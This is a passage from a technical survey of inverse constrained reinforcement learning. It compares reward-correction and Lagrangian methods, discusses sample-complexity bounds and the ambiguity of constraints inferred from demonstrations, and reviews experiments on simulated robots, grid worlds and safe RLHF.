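The method assumes that the expert is safe, so the penalty pushes the cost of the expert's steps towards zero. The regulariser of Anwar and colleagues also acts on the learner's trajectories, whereas the new penalty lets the cost grow wherever the expert did not go.

They also split the critic, the network that estimates Q-values. The reward is fixed during training but the learned cost keeps changing, so a single critic for both has to keep relearning reward estimates that were already right. Because Q-values are additive, one critic can estimate future reward and another future cost, and the policy can use the difference. Constrained solvers already have separate critics because they need to measure cost separately.

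The last change is to reset a network's final layer periodically during training. Networks tend to lose their ability to adapt after long training, and here early training favours the unconstrained policy, because the learner knows the reward from the start but learns the cost only later. In the version with separate critics, Hugessen and colleagues reset only the cost critic, which preserves the reward estimates.

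### Results on simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested the method on five tasks from a benchmark for constraint inference that runs on the physics simulator MuJoCo: Ant, Half Cheetah, Walker, Swimmer and Inverted Pendulum. The hidden constraint usually limits the agent's position along one axis. They trained each version for 5 million steps with five random seeds.

They measured feasible reward, the reward an agent collects before its first violation in an episode, and the violation rate, the share of episodes with at least one violation. Their main comparison was with MECL, the benchmark's version of Anwar and colleagues' constrained method, and they also compared against GACL, an older IRL method. They summarised results across the five tasks using the mean, the median, the mean of the middle half of the runs, and the average shortfall from a target score.

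| Comparison over all five tasks | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base against MECL | Generally higher, but not always significantly | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |
| Improved version against MECL | Significantly higher on all four statistics | Significantly lower on three of four statistics |

The penalty on the expert's data made the biggest difference, especially for Walker. It raised feasible reward significantly on three of the four statistics, with a small and insignificant rise in violations. Neither separate critics nor resets helped on their own, but together they helped slightly.

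Results varied a lot between seeds, which the averages don't show. In three of the five tasks, at least one version of the new method earned clearly more feasible reward than MECL at a similar violation rate. In the other two, the confidence intervals overlapped for both measures.

Earlier work had found constrained methods more robust to bad demonstrations, so Hugessen and colleagues repeated the Half Cheetah test with data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the expert's trajectories contained at least one violation. GACL earned no feasible reward in any test. The improved version earned more than MECL in all three, but the difference was significant only at 20%. The improved version and MECL both had violation rates near zero, even when most demonstrations were unsafe. Because a single violation makes a trajectory unsafe, most steps in the data may still have been safe.

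Hugessen and colleagues point out that some of the improvement could come from the change of algorithm rather than from removing the multiplier. Their method updates the policy with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience, while MECL uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which learns from fresh experience. To separate the two effects, they built a constrained method with SAC and tested six combinations of learning rates for 3 million steps each, but none performed consistently well across the tasks.

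This failure might mean that the multiplier makes training fragile, as Hugessen and colleagues suspect, or that their version lacked something. Kim and colleagues did get a constrained method to work with SAC, but they used extra components, such as rounds of behaviour cloning, that Hugessen and colleagues left out. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that some implementations of IRL can compete with constrained methods, but that they cannot call IRL strictly better. Ease of use is a stronger point in IRL's favour, since they tuned only the cost function's learning rate for each task and tried just two values.

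### How many samples does each approach need?

Yue and colleagues compared the two approaches in theory. In their setting there are S states and A actions, and the learner can ask about any state and action. Each query returns a next state and an example of what the expert does in the state. Many corrections or cost functions can explain the same expert, so the learner estimates the whole set of them. Yue and colleagues calculate how many queries are enough to bring the estimated set within a distance ε of the true one. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the numbers are

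reward correction: 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

constrained solver: γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²),

where γ is the discount factor, R is the largest possible reward and σ is a constant discussed below. The bound for the constrained solver is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)². This is 100 at a discount of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99.

Yue and colleagues trace the difference to the reward advantage, which is how much more reward an action would lead to than the expert's behaviour. A positive advantage marks an avoided action as a violation, so a learner that infers an explicit cost function has to estimate the advantage of every action the expert avoids. A learner that only corrects the reward doesn't need these estimates, only a correction that leaves no action looking better than the expert's.

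σ also depends on the advantage. It grows as the smallest nonzero advantage shrinks, because small advantages are hard to tell from zero. If rewards and costs are at most 1 and the discount is 0.99, σ² is about 12 times 4R² when the smallest advantage is 1, and about 1,200 times 4R² when it is 0.1. The bounds can therefore differ by much more than a factor of 10,000.

However, both numbers are upper bounds on the samples needed, and a better proof might show that far fewer are enough for the constrained solver. Proving that it needs more samples than reward correction would require a lower bound for it that exceeds the upper bound for reward correction. Yue and colleagues compare only the upper bounds, so their theorems do not establish their conclusion that the constrained solver requires more samples. The two formulas also use ε differently, since it is an error in a reward in one and an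 error in a cost in the other.

Their experiments point the same way. In four small grid worlds, the reward and cost of the policies from reward correction settled sooner. On Half Cheetah, with three random seeds, reward correction also reached a violation rate of zero earlier. The discount in the grid worlds was only 0.7, at which the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is about 11, so these tests are weak evidence about the very large gaps that the bounds allow at 0.99. Reward correction did worse when the researchers reused the results in altered environments, where the corrections led to unsafe behaviour.

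### When the best policy is a mixture

In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues prove two results that seem to contradict the reduction to IRL. First, in some constrained problems, every reward function that IRL could infer from an optimal expert has unsafe optimal policies. Second, when experts with different rewards share a constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains all of them.

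A simple example shows the difficulty. An agent chooses once between a risky action, with reward 1 and cost 1, and an idle action, with reward 0 and cost 0. Its average cost must not exceed 0.5. If it takes the risky action with probability p, its average reward and average cost are both p, so the best it can do is choose each action with probability 0.5.

If a fixed penalty w on the risky action replaces the budget, the agent's expected payoff is (1 − w)p. As with the softened constraint in the two-route example, every mixture is optimal when w = 1, and otherwise the optimal p is 1 if w < 1 and 0 if w > 1. No fixed penalty makes the even mixture the only optimum.

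From an expert who mixes two actions, IRL can infer only that the actions are equally valuable. A learner that optimises the inferred reward may therefore pick any policy, safe or not. Lindner and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which each action has its own cost with a budget of one half. The even mixture is then the only safe policy, but IRL must treat all policies as equally good.

Hugessen and colleagues' theorem still holds here. If the expert mixes evenly, the game's payoff is (1 − w)(0.5 − p). Its value in the shorter game is 0, reached at w = 1, and the longer game has the same value. The theorem is about the solution of the game, which includes a policy as well as a penalty. The cost player can exploit any policy except p = 0.5. At p = 0.6, for example, raising w to 5 makes the payoff 0.4, and at p = 0.4, lowering w to 0 makes it 0.1. A learner that trains against a changing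 cost can therefore end up with the right mixture. Lindner and colleagues consider what happens when someone keeps only the final penalty and optimises a new policy against it, which loses the information about the mixture.

In practice, the entropy bonus that many methods add breaks the tie. If the bonus has weight α, the agent takes the risky action with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp((w − 1)/α)).

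A penalty of 1 now gives p = 0.5. For a budget of 0.25 and an α of 0.1, a penalty of about 1.11 gives the required p = 0.25. A fixed penalty can therefore reproduce a randomising expert, but the penalty needed depends on the bonus and the reward for the risky action as well as on the constraint.

The problem is much smaller for hard constraints. An agent that must never violate a constraint doesn't need to randomise, and any sufficiently large penalty will prevent violations. Most of the constraints in Hugessen and colleagues' robot tests are limits on position, so the tests give little information about constraints with nonzero budgets. Yue and colleagues' bound for the constrained solver also doesn't cover cases like the example, because it assumes either a hard constraint or an expert who never randomises.

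### One penalty for several tasks

A shared penalty may not exist. Consider a second task in which the risky action gives a reward of 2 and everything else stays the same. The even mixture is still the best policy that meets the budget, but the two actions now tie at a penalty of 2, instead of 1 as in the original task. With a penalty of 1 in the second task, the agent always takes the risky action and uses twice its budget. With a penalty of 2 in the original task, it never takes the risky action and misses a reward of 0.5 that it could have earned within its budget.

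A constrained solver handles both tasks with the same cost function and budget because it finds a new Lagrange multiplier for each task, as Kim and colleagues' multi-task method does.

Lindner and colleagues tested this in 10-by-10 grid worlds with 20 goal cells and 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times on average. They ran three versions of IRL on 100 random seeds. One version was given every expert's true reward and learned only a shared penalty, so it was in effect a reward correction for several tasks. None of the three learned safe policies, even when tested on the same grid and the same kind of rewards as in the demonstrations. CoCoRL, which passes its inferred costs and budgets to a constrained solver, was consistently safe.

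Experts with different rewards can share a hard constraint without this difficulty, since a ban applies whatever the reward is. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a method that groups unlabelled demonstrations by preference while inferring one set of forbidden cells for everyone. In a 6-by-6 grid, the method was given ten demonstrations from an expert who prefers grass and ten from one who prefers rocks. It found the forbidden water cells, but it also banned some harmless cells that neither expert had visited.

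### Keeping the budget without the usual solver

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues deal with mixtures by continuing to update the multiplier after training. They train a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input alongside the state, so that it learns the best response to a range of multiplier values. During deployment, the multiplier rises when the agent exceeds the constraint limit and falls when the agent stays below it.

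Suppose the agent in the example faces its choice repeatedly and the price moves by 0.2 each time. At a price of 0.9, the agent takes the risky action, which raises the price to 1.1. It then takes the idle action, which lowers the price back to 0.9. The agent therefore takes the risky action half the time, even though it follows a deterministic policy at each moment. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that such an agent meets its constraints in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to the size of the price steps. The proof requires that some policy satisfies every constraint with some slack. The agent also has to know the cost function and the budget while it is running, and a reward correction does not provide them separately.

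It is also possible to fix the penalty and charge it only on the excess over the budget. In the example, the agent would maximise

p − λ max(p − 0.5, 0).

For any λ above 1, this objective has a single best solution at p = 0.5. Below that point, more risk brings more reward. Above it, each extra unit of reward adds more than one unit of penalty. The penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so it can't be written as a reward for individual steps. During training, it acts like a weight on the cost that equals λ when the policy is over budget and 0 otherwise.

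Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply this to language models. The existing method, Safe RLHF, trains one network to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm under a limit, using a multiplier on harm that is adjusted during training. The harm scores are learned from people's judgements of responses rather than from demonstrations, but training the policy involves the same constrained problem. Pandit and colleagues instead use a fixed penalty on harm above the limit. They prove that the optimum exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty is at least the largest reward divided by ε, though in practice they choose a moderate value by trial. People who compared the two methods' responses to 1,172 prompts preferred the new method's 59% of the time for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted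 as half. On 120 prompts designed to get around the safety training, 106 of the new method's responses were safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's, according to the new method's own harm score. Pandit and colleagues also replaced the network that scores harm, training theirs on 2,500 responses labelled safe or unsafe, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from dropping the multiplier.

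## Do demonstrations determine the constraint?

Every method described so far returns a single constraint, although many constraints usually explain the same demonstrations. Suppose route A in the two-route example is a corridor of three cells, and only the middle one is dangerous. The expert takes route B and earns 1 instead of 2. Forbidding only the middle cell explains this choice, but forbidding all three cells, or every cell the expert did not visit, explains it equally well.

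The corridor alone allows seven explanations, because forbidding any one, any two or all three of its cells closes it. Each explanation leaves route B as the only route, so the maximum-likelihood formula gives the expert's behaviour a probability of 1 under all seven. More recordings of the same trip would not rule any of them out.

The explanations differ only in places where the expert never goes, and Kim and colleagues see no clear way to choose between them. The choice matters when a robot gets a new task. A learner that forbids all three cells keeps the robot out of the two harmless ones. If it forbids only the first cell, a robot that enters the corridor from the far end will drive into the dangerous one.

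### The smallest constraint that fits

When several constraints fit the demonstrations, the usual choice is the smallest. Papadopoulos and Vouros describe inverse constrained reinforcement learning as a search for the smallest set of constraints that makes the demonstrations most likely. Finding that set exactly is intractable, so methods like Scobee and Sastry's search greedily.

The rule eliminates the explanation that forbids everything unvisited, but it does not always leave a single answer. Three of the seven explanations for the corridor forbid exactly one cell. The unconstrained expert enters each of these cells on 73% of its trips, so a greedy search would have to pick one arbitrarily. The meaning of "smallest" also depends on the list of candidates. If forty of the cells are water, a ban on water counts as one constraint when the list includes terrain types and as forty when it includes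 only cells.

Preferring small constraints means assuming that a place is safe unless the expert's behaviour would be hard to explain if it were. This assumption works well in a warehouse, where the floor is mostly open with a few obstacles, but poorly on a mountain ridge, where most places off the path are dangerous and the expert has little reason to go near them anyway.

The rule also assumes a competent expert, as does all inference from forgone reward. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) conjectures that, given poor demonstrations, its method would find some other constraint that makes the poor behaviour optimal.

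### Every cost that fits

A learner can describe all the constraints that fit the demonstrations instead of choosing one. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call a cost function feasible if the expert's policy is optimal in the constrained problem it defines. They keep the feasible functions that penalise the fewest state-action pairs, then work out the form each must take, action by action.

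For each action, their description compares the reward advantage from their sample-size comparison with the excess cost, which is the extra expected cost of taking the action once and then following the expert's policy.

| The expert's use of the action | Reward advantage | Excess cost in every function of the set |
|---|---|---|
| Takes it | Any | Zero |
| Never takes it | Positive | Positive |
| Never takes it | Zero or negative | Zero or negative |

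The second row restates the inference from forgone reward. Yue and colleagues also prove that an action with higher reward can go unused only if the expert has exhausted the budget. Otherwise, the expert could have taken that action occasionally and earned more reward.

The last row of the table follows from the preference for small constraints and gives no information about danger. Suppose there is a third route, worth −2, that ends at a cliff. The expert would avoid it with or without the cliff. A cost function that penalises the cliff explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but the preference for small constraints rules it out because it penalises one more action than necessary.

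Ties in reward are less clear. In their informal explanation, Yue and colleagues argue that a route with the same reward as the expert's must be forbidden if the expert never takes it, but their lemma puts such a route in the last row. The lemma is easier to defend, because an expert with two equally good routes may take only one of them out of habit.

For a hard constraint, the cost of an unused action with a positive reward advantage is that advantage multiplied by any positive number, and every other action has zero cost. In the corridor example, turning into the corridor has a reward advantage of 2 − 1 = 1, so its cost can be 0.01 or 1,000. Assigning all the cost to the turn at the fork is enough to keep an agent on route B, but it does not show that the danger lies further into the corridor.

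The description, like the sample bound, excludes experts who randomise under a soft constraint. In the earlier example, the expert mixes a risky action (cost 1) and an idle one (cost 0) equally, so the expected cost is 0.5. The risky action therefore has an excess cost of 0.5 and the idle one −0.5, but the table requires zero for both. The description also assumes that the expert's policy is known in every state where it is defined, but recordings show it only along the expert's own paths, so they don't show what the expert would do in the middle of the corridor.

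Yue and colleagues compared reward corrections with cost functions in 2025. Demonstrations determine reward corrections even less than they determine cost functions, because a correction can be positive. A bonus of 1.5 for driving along route B explains the expert's behaviour as well as a penalty of 1.5 for entering the corridor, but the bonus contains no information about danger.

### What an unknown reward adds

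All of this assumes a known reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour has an ambiguity of its own, even without any constraint. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, expert behaviour determines a reward only up to a potential, which is a number η(s) attached to each state. Potential shaping changes the reward from r(s, a) to

r(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. The agent collects η(s) for being in a state and pays the discounted potential of the state it moves to. Over a whole trajectory, each payment cancels against the next collection, and only η(s₀), the potential of the starting state, remains. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

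For example, suppose γ is 0.9, one cell has a potential of 10 and all other cells have a potential of 0. The agent now gets a penalty of 9 for entering the cell and receives 10 on the next step, which is worth 9 after discounting. An observer who saw only the penalty would think the cell was a hazard, although the shaping doesn't discourage the agent from entering it. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a fixed starting distribution and fixed transition probabilities, the only other reward changes that preserve the optimal behaviour are in places the optimal policy never visits.

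Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer the reward of an expert who obeys a known constraint, the reverse of the problem in most of the work above. They prove that when the constraint is active, meaning that the expert is right at its limit, potential shaping no longer covers all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour. Adding any positive multiple of the constraint's cost function to the reward also leaves that behaviour unchanged.

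They illustrate this with a single state and two actions. The true rewards are 0 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, and the expert receives an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. Without a constraint, the expert would take action 2 about 88% of the time, but a constraint limits this to 75%, so the expert takes it 75% of the time. Someone who ignored the constraint would conclude that the reward for action 2 is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 higher than the reward for action 1, because an unconstrained expert with that difference would also choose action 2 75% of the time. Someone who knows about the constraint can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because the expert would behave the same way whether the reward for action 2 were 2 or 200.

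The theorem also shows that lowering the reward of an action the expert never takes doesn't change the expert's behaviour. This is why the two-route example gave a lower bound on the penalty but no upper bound. With an entropy bonus, lowering the reward does change the behaviour, because the expert takes every action occasionally.

If neither the reward nor the constraint is known, the example has many more solutions. The expert might value action 2 at 1.10 and have no constraint, or value it at 2 and have a limit of 75%, so behaviour in this one situation cannot show whether a constraint exists. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* identifies this as the main difficulty in learning both together, and suggests that someone would have to state which combinations of reward and constraint they prefer.

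Restricting the reward can remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the data exactly determine the reward if it is a weighted sum of chosen features and no such sum can reproduce either potential shaping or the cost of the constraint. If the dynamics are known, an engineer can check this condition by computing the ranks of a few matrices. The result depends on the choice of features, though, because the proof assumes that the true reward is one of the weighted sums.

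### Where failure is inevitable

Some ambiguity would remain even if the reward were known and the demonstrations were perfect, because a machine cannot stop or turn instantly. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person driving a car through a forest without hitting a tree. The failure set contains the states where the car has hit the tree. The backward reachable tube is larger because it contains every state from which the driver can no longer be sure of avoiding the tree.

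A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If it is heading for the tree at that speed from 15 metres away, with no room to swerve, it is already in the tube. At 10 metres per second it needs only about 6 metres, so the same spot is safe.

Qadri and colleagues prove that avoiding the failure set and avoiding the whole tube lead to the same best policies. A policy that enters the tube will eventually hit the tree, so a policy that never hits the tree must also stay out of the tube. The tube contains the failure set, so a policy that stays out of the tube never hits the tree. The two constraints therefore allow the same policies, and we can't distinguish them using recordings of a safe driver. The same reasoning applies to every set between the two, such as the tree plus the last few metres in front of it.

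They then work out which of these sets a learner ends up with. The learner starts with no constraint, and its entropy bonus makes it visit every state. A classifier then compares the learner's states with the expert's. The best possible classifier gives each state the score

log(how often the learner visits it / how often the expert visits it).

The expert never enters the tube, so the score there is infinite. If the expert visits every safe state at least occasionally, the score is finite everywhere else, so after a single round the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

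The result depends largely on that proviso. The classifier forbids whatever the expert does not visit, so it recovers the tube only if the recordings cover everything outside it. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. With fewer recordings, the learner would also forbid every safe place that the expert did not visit.

The proof also assumes that disturbances such as wind are as bad as they can be. The tube is the set of states from which the worst possible disturbance would push the car into the tree. In ordinary weather a driver might pass through the edge of the tube without harm, and the recordings would then show part of the tube as safe.

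Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car, described by its position and heading, that had to drive around a circular obstacle. They built an agile version and a sluggish version that could change its speed and direction only about half as much. For each version, they trained experts that were given the obstacle's location and recorded about 200 of their trips between different starting points and goals. They then ran Kim and colleagues' multi-task method for five rounds, and separately computed the true tubes with a numerical solver on a grid of 8 million points.

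The sluggish car's true tube was larger than the agile car's, and the learned constraints resembled the tubes. The classification scores were computed against the obstacle itself, so the evidence that the learned sets match the tubes comes mainly from comparing plots. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in the experts' coverage. They limited the number of trips because each training round requires a full reinforcement learning run for every trip.

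The experiment also suggests why earlier work seemed to recover the true constraint. Researchers have mostly tested constraint inference on agile robots, which can turn away from a hazard almost at the last moment. Such a robot's tube is barely larger than its failure set, so the two are hard to distinguish.

Qadri and colleagues compare learning the tube instead of the failure set to learning a value function instead of a reward. The failure set and the reward describe each state on its own, while the tube and the value function take the future into account. The likeness is exact in control theory, where engineers compute the tube from a safety value function. This function gives the closest the car will come to the tree if the driver steers as well as possible against the worst possible disturbance. The tube is the set of states where the function is negative.

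A value function and the tube both make a good policy easier to find, because an agent can use them to avoid trouble without planning far ahead. But they also depend on the machine's dynamics, so a constraint learned from a sluggish car is too strict for an agile one.

Qadri and colleagues propose, as future work, recovering the failure set itself by recording several machines with different dynamics and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. This would work best if at least one of the machines was very agile, since the overlap can never be larger than the smallest tube.

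### Demonstrations of more tasks

The coverage of the demonstrations is easier to improve than the dynamics. In the corridor example, suppose a second expert on a different errand drives into the first cell and backs out. This rules out every explanation that forbids the first cell, leaving three of the seven. If a third expert enters the last cell from the far end, only the explanation that forbids just the middle cell remains. However, if the first cell is too narrow to back out of, it belongs to the tube, and no careful expert will enter it on any errand. Demonstrations of more tasks can therefore shrink a learned constraint to the tube but no further.

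Kim and colleagues calculate how many tasks it would take to determine a constraint completely. They represent a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, so each policy is a point in a space with one dimension per pair. The constraint is a flat boundary in this space, and an expert whose constraint is active lies on it. Determining such a boundary in n dimensions takes n independent points. A 10-by-10 grid with four actions has 400 state-action pairs, so it would take 400 different optimal experts, and even they would determine the cost function only up to scale.

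The experts must also sometimes take every possible action, because the proof excludes points on the boundary of the space. An expert under a hard constraint never enters the forbidden states, so it cannot satisfy this condition. The calculation therefore applies only to soft constraints.

Kim and colleagues consider complete recovery of the constraint too strong a goal, because an agent needs to know the constraint only where its tasks give it a reason to go. They prove that if tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution and the learner sees enough of them, the learned policies will on average be nearly as safe on new tasks as the experts would be, and will collect nearly as much reward. The number of tasks required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, but halving the allowed error requires four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee is an average,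 the learner can still do badly on an unusual task.

Their maze experiment with ten tasks supports this view. It approximately recovered the walls, but the ant matched the experts' reward and safety after a single round of constraint learning, and the map of the walls took several more rounds to become accurate, so the ant was behaving safely on these tasks before it had identified the constraint.

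Ten tasks were enough there, far fewer than the calculated number, probably because the neural network generalises from each recorded position to nearby ones. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses the same multi-task method to find the unsafe states that a controller must avoid.

Tasks can also be chosen for what they would reveal about the constraint. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates its own uncertainty, to the demonstrations so far. They use it to pick a new start and goal, request a demonstration between them, and repeat. In simulations and on physical robots, this gave more accurate constraints than picking starts and goals at random. On a robot arm with seven joints, the learned map of an obstacle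 marked fewer safe places as unsafe and fewer unsafe places as safe. The method needs an expert who is available to give further demonstrations, so a fixed set of recordings is not enough.

### Treating unvisited states as unlabelled

If no further demonstrations are available, the learner can at least avoid treating every unvisited state as forbidden. A trajectory with a higher reward than the expert's must break the constraint somewhere, but most of its states may be safe. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, use a machine-learning technique for training a classifier when only one class has labels. They label states in the demonstrations safe and leave states in the learner's higher-reward trajectories unlabelled.

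To find unlabelled states that are almost certainly unsafe, their method measures how far each unlabelled state is from the nearest demonstrated states and marks it as unsafe if that distance exceeds a threshold. An ordinary classifier then learns to separate the marked states from the demonstrated ones. The method alternates this step with policy updates, as Anwar and colleagues' does, but it keeps the marked states from earlier rounds because the classifier otherwise tends to forget the regions the policy has already learned to avoid.

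In the corridor, the first and last cells are close to the expert's route and the middle one is further away. A suitable threshold would mark only the middle cell as unsafe, which happens to be correct. If the hazard were in the first cell, the same threshold would miss it and wrongly mark the middle cell. The method replaces the preference for small constraints with an assumption that danger lies some distance from where experts go.

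Careful experts often pass close to a hazard, so this assumption can fail. To compensate, Peng and Billard mark one more state per trajectory as unsafe, the one closest to those already marked. They admit that choosing the threshold is tricky, but regard a parameter of this kind as inevitable because infinitely many constraints fit the data. At a threshold of zero, the method would forbid nearly everything the experts did not visit.

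They compared the new method with Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method on several simulated tasks. With four demonstrations in a two-dimensional task and ten in a three-dimensional one, the new method learned obstacle shapes more accurately, and its policies almost never touched the obstacles. The older method marked as forbidden some states that the demonstrations passed through. This can happen where the expert's and the learner's paths overlap, because the two halves of the older method's training update conflict there.

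In a test with hidden speed limits, the overlap between the true and learned constraints was 0.87 for the new method and 0.77 for the older one. The new method's policy exceeded the limit on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28% for the older one. Both sets of figures varied a good deal between runs.

The learned constraints still covered too much. In a separate test on the three-dimensional task, the method identified 94% of the truly forbidden points, but only 48% of the points it marked were truly forbidden. The policy was unsafe on fewer than 1% of steps, so marking too many points did not harm safety on this task, although it would block routes on others. The threshold also strongly affected performance. For a robot with 18 state dimensions, where distance has no natural unit, Peng and Billard set it by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were unsafe.

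### Experts who differ

Pooling demonstrations helps only if the experts share the constraint. Suppose cars may use a bridge but heavy lorries may not. If a learner pools recordings of both, it infers from the cars' trips that the bridge is allowed and sends a lorry across it. Liu and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Qiao and others for this case. It first learns how each kind of expert tends to behave, without being told which expert made which recording, and uses this to sort the recordings into groups. It then alternates between inferring a separate constraint for each group and training a policy to match.

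Sorting introduces a new ambiguity, because a group of drivers who avoid the bridge may be obeying a ban or may only prefer the river road. The method assumes the groups differ in their constraints, while the multi-objective method of Shah and colleagues assumes they differ in their preferences and share one set of forbidden states.

Shah and colleagues estimate the probability that each recording belongs to each group, update each group's reward to fit its recordings, and then forbid the unvisited state whose exclusion most improves the fit across all groups. The search stops at a threshold, as in Scobee and Sastry's method. Judging a ban across all groups matters because avoiding a state is much stronger evidence of a constraint when at least one group would gain by entering it.

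On a 5-by-5 grid, the method's constraint had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two earlier methods that assume a single kind of expert. If each cell is marked as either forbidden or allowed, the error is the share of cells marked wrongly, so 0.027 is less than one of the 25 cells.

In another test, Shah and colleagues ran their method on the same mixed recordings with one group instead of two, using 50 random data sets. The error was 0.027 with one group and 0.023 with two, a gap much smaller than the variation between data sets. Recall, the share of forbidden cells that the method found, rose only from 94% to 96%. Most of this improvement over the earlier methods must therefore come from something other than the separate groups, possibly from learning the reward along with the constraint.

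The method fit the recordings slightly better with two groups, and separate groups might matter more when preferences conflict more sharply. However, someone has to choose the number of groups in advance, and the method handles only hard constraints. As in the corridor, its mistakes come from limited coverage. The share of harmless cells it banned rose slightly as the grid grew from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10, because 20 recordings covered less of the larger grid.

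## How strict should an inferred constraint be, and how sure can one be of it?

Suppose the safe following distance on some road is 20 metres, and a learner has to infer it from recordings of careful drivers. It might infer 12 metres or 60, and it might attach 90% confidence to its answer. The word "calibration" is used for both the limit and the confidence. The limit is well calibrated if it is as strict as the true one. The confidence is well calibrated if limits given with 90% confidence are right about nine times in ten. A learner that always answers 60 metres can be almost certain that its limit is strict enough, even though that limit is three times the true distance.

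### A cost means nothing without its budget

Multiplying a cost function and its budget by the same positive number doesn't change which policies the constraint allows. A cost of 1 per collision with a budget of 0.1 is the same constraint as a cost of 10 with a budget of 1, so we can't infer anything about strictness from a learned cost without knowing its budget.

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* uses this freedom to fix the budget in advance and learn only the cost. This loses nothing if the cost function can take any value, but the method's neural network outputs only values between 0 and 1, so the choice of budget matters. With a budget of 0.99, and ignoring discounting, a route breaks the limit as soon as it crosses one cell with a cost of 1. With a budget of 5.99 it must cross six such cells, so the learner has to mark more cells to rule out the same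 route. In tests with budgets of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99 on two grids, the larger budgets produced more high-cost cells and larger errors.

A hard constraint has a budget of zero, which no rescaling changes, so its strictness depends only on which states have a nonzero cost. Solvers for neural constraints usually get a small positive budget instead, as in Anwar and colleagues' method, so the policy may still visit a state with a tiny learned cost.

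Safe demonstrations also cannot show how bad a violation is, because they set no upper bound on the penalty. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers the severity by having people sort recordings, including bad ones, into ranked groups. The usual model of such rankings captures only which recording is better, so people also state how far apart the groups are, for example that the step from good to bad is about twice the step from bad to worst. The algorithm then looks for penalties that reproduce those gaps. This can separate an obstacle with a penalty of 10 from one with a penalty of 100, but somebody has to record the violations and judge the gaps.

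### Too loose and too strict

An agent that maximises reward will exploit any looseness in a constraint. If a robot earns more reward the further backwards it runs, and the learned limit is half a metre beyond the true one, the robot will run the extra half metre in nearly every episode. A constraint that is slightly too strict does little harm, but a stricter one can make the task impossible. A robot 50 centimetres wide can still pass through a one-metre corridor if the learner wrongly forbids 20 centimetres along each wall, but not if it forbids 30.

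Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this when they built the benchmark that Hugessen and colleagues later used. Besides simulated robots, it includes a driving task in which a car must reach its destination among traffic recorded on German motorways. To choose the limits, they trained cars that were told the constraint, so that only its strictness could cause trouble. They first tried a gap of 60 metres, which follows the usual two-second recommendation at the average speed of about 30 metres per second, but the car kept driving off the road to maintain it. A gap of 40 metres also failed, and they settled on 20. A speed limit of 35 metres per second failed too, because in many scenarios the car was already going faster than that at the start.

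The benchmark's "true" gap is therefore much smaller than the one drivers are advised to keep, and a car that keeps to it isn't necessarily driving safely. None of the methods Liu and colleagues tested could reliably prevent collisions.

An overly strict constraint is hard to notice on the original task. On four 7-by-7 grids, Liu and colleagues found that the learned constraints were mostly larger than the true ones, even for methods that penalise the size of the constraint. Most of the resulting policies still matched the expert's well, because the extra forbidden cells were ones the agent had no reason to visit.

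### Learning a limit on the average

Most of the early methods look for hard constraints, while the method with the fixed budget looks for a soft one.

The method alternates between two steps. It first finds the policy that earns the most reward within the budget under the current cost function, and adds it to a collection. It then chooses a new cost function that maximises the lowest cost of any policy in the collection, while keeping the expert's cost within the budget. Policies that earn more reward than the expert are pushed over the budget one after another. If there are finitely many policies and no other policy earns exactly the same reward as the expert's, the process ends with a policy that produces the same trajectories as the expert.

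The proof shows how little we learn from this about the constraint itself. It uses a cost function equal to the reward multiplied by a constant, chosen so that the expert's total cost equals the budget. In the two-route example, route B would then cost exactly the budget and route A twice as much. This cost function explains the expert's behaviour perfectly, but it only caps the total reward, so it would also forbid a safe third route that paid 3.

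The practical version does not keep the guarantee. It averages over the collection instead of searching for the lowest-cost policy. It penalises the expert's cost only when that cost exceeds the budget, because the usual Lagrange multiplier oscillated in a test on one grid. It also gives more weight to trajectories that differ from the expert's.

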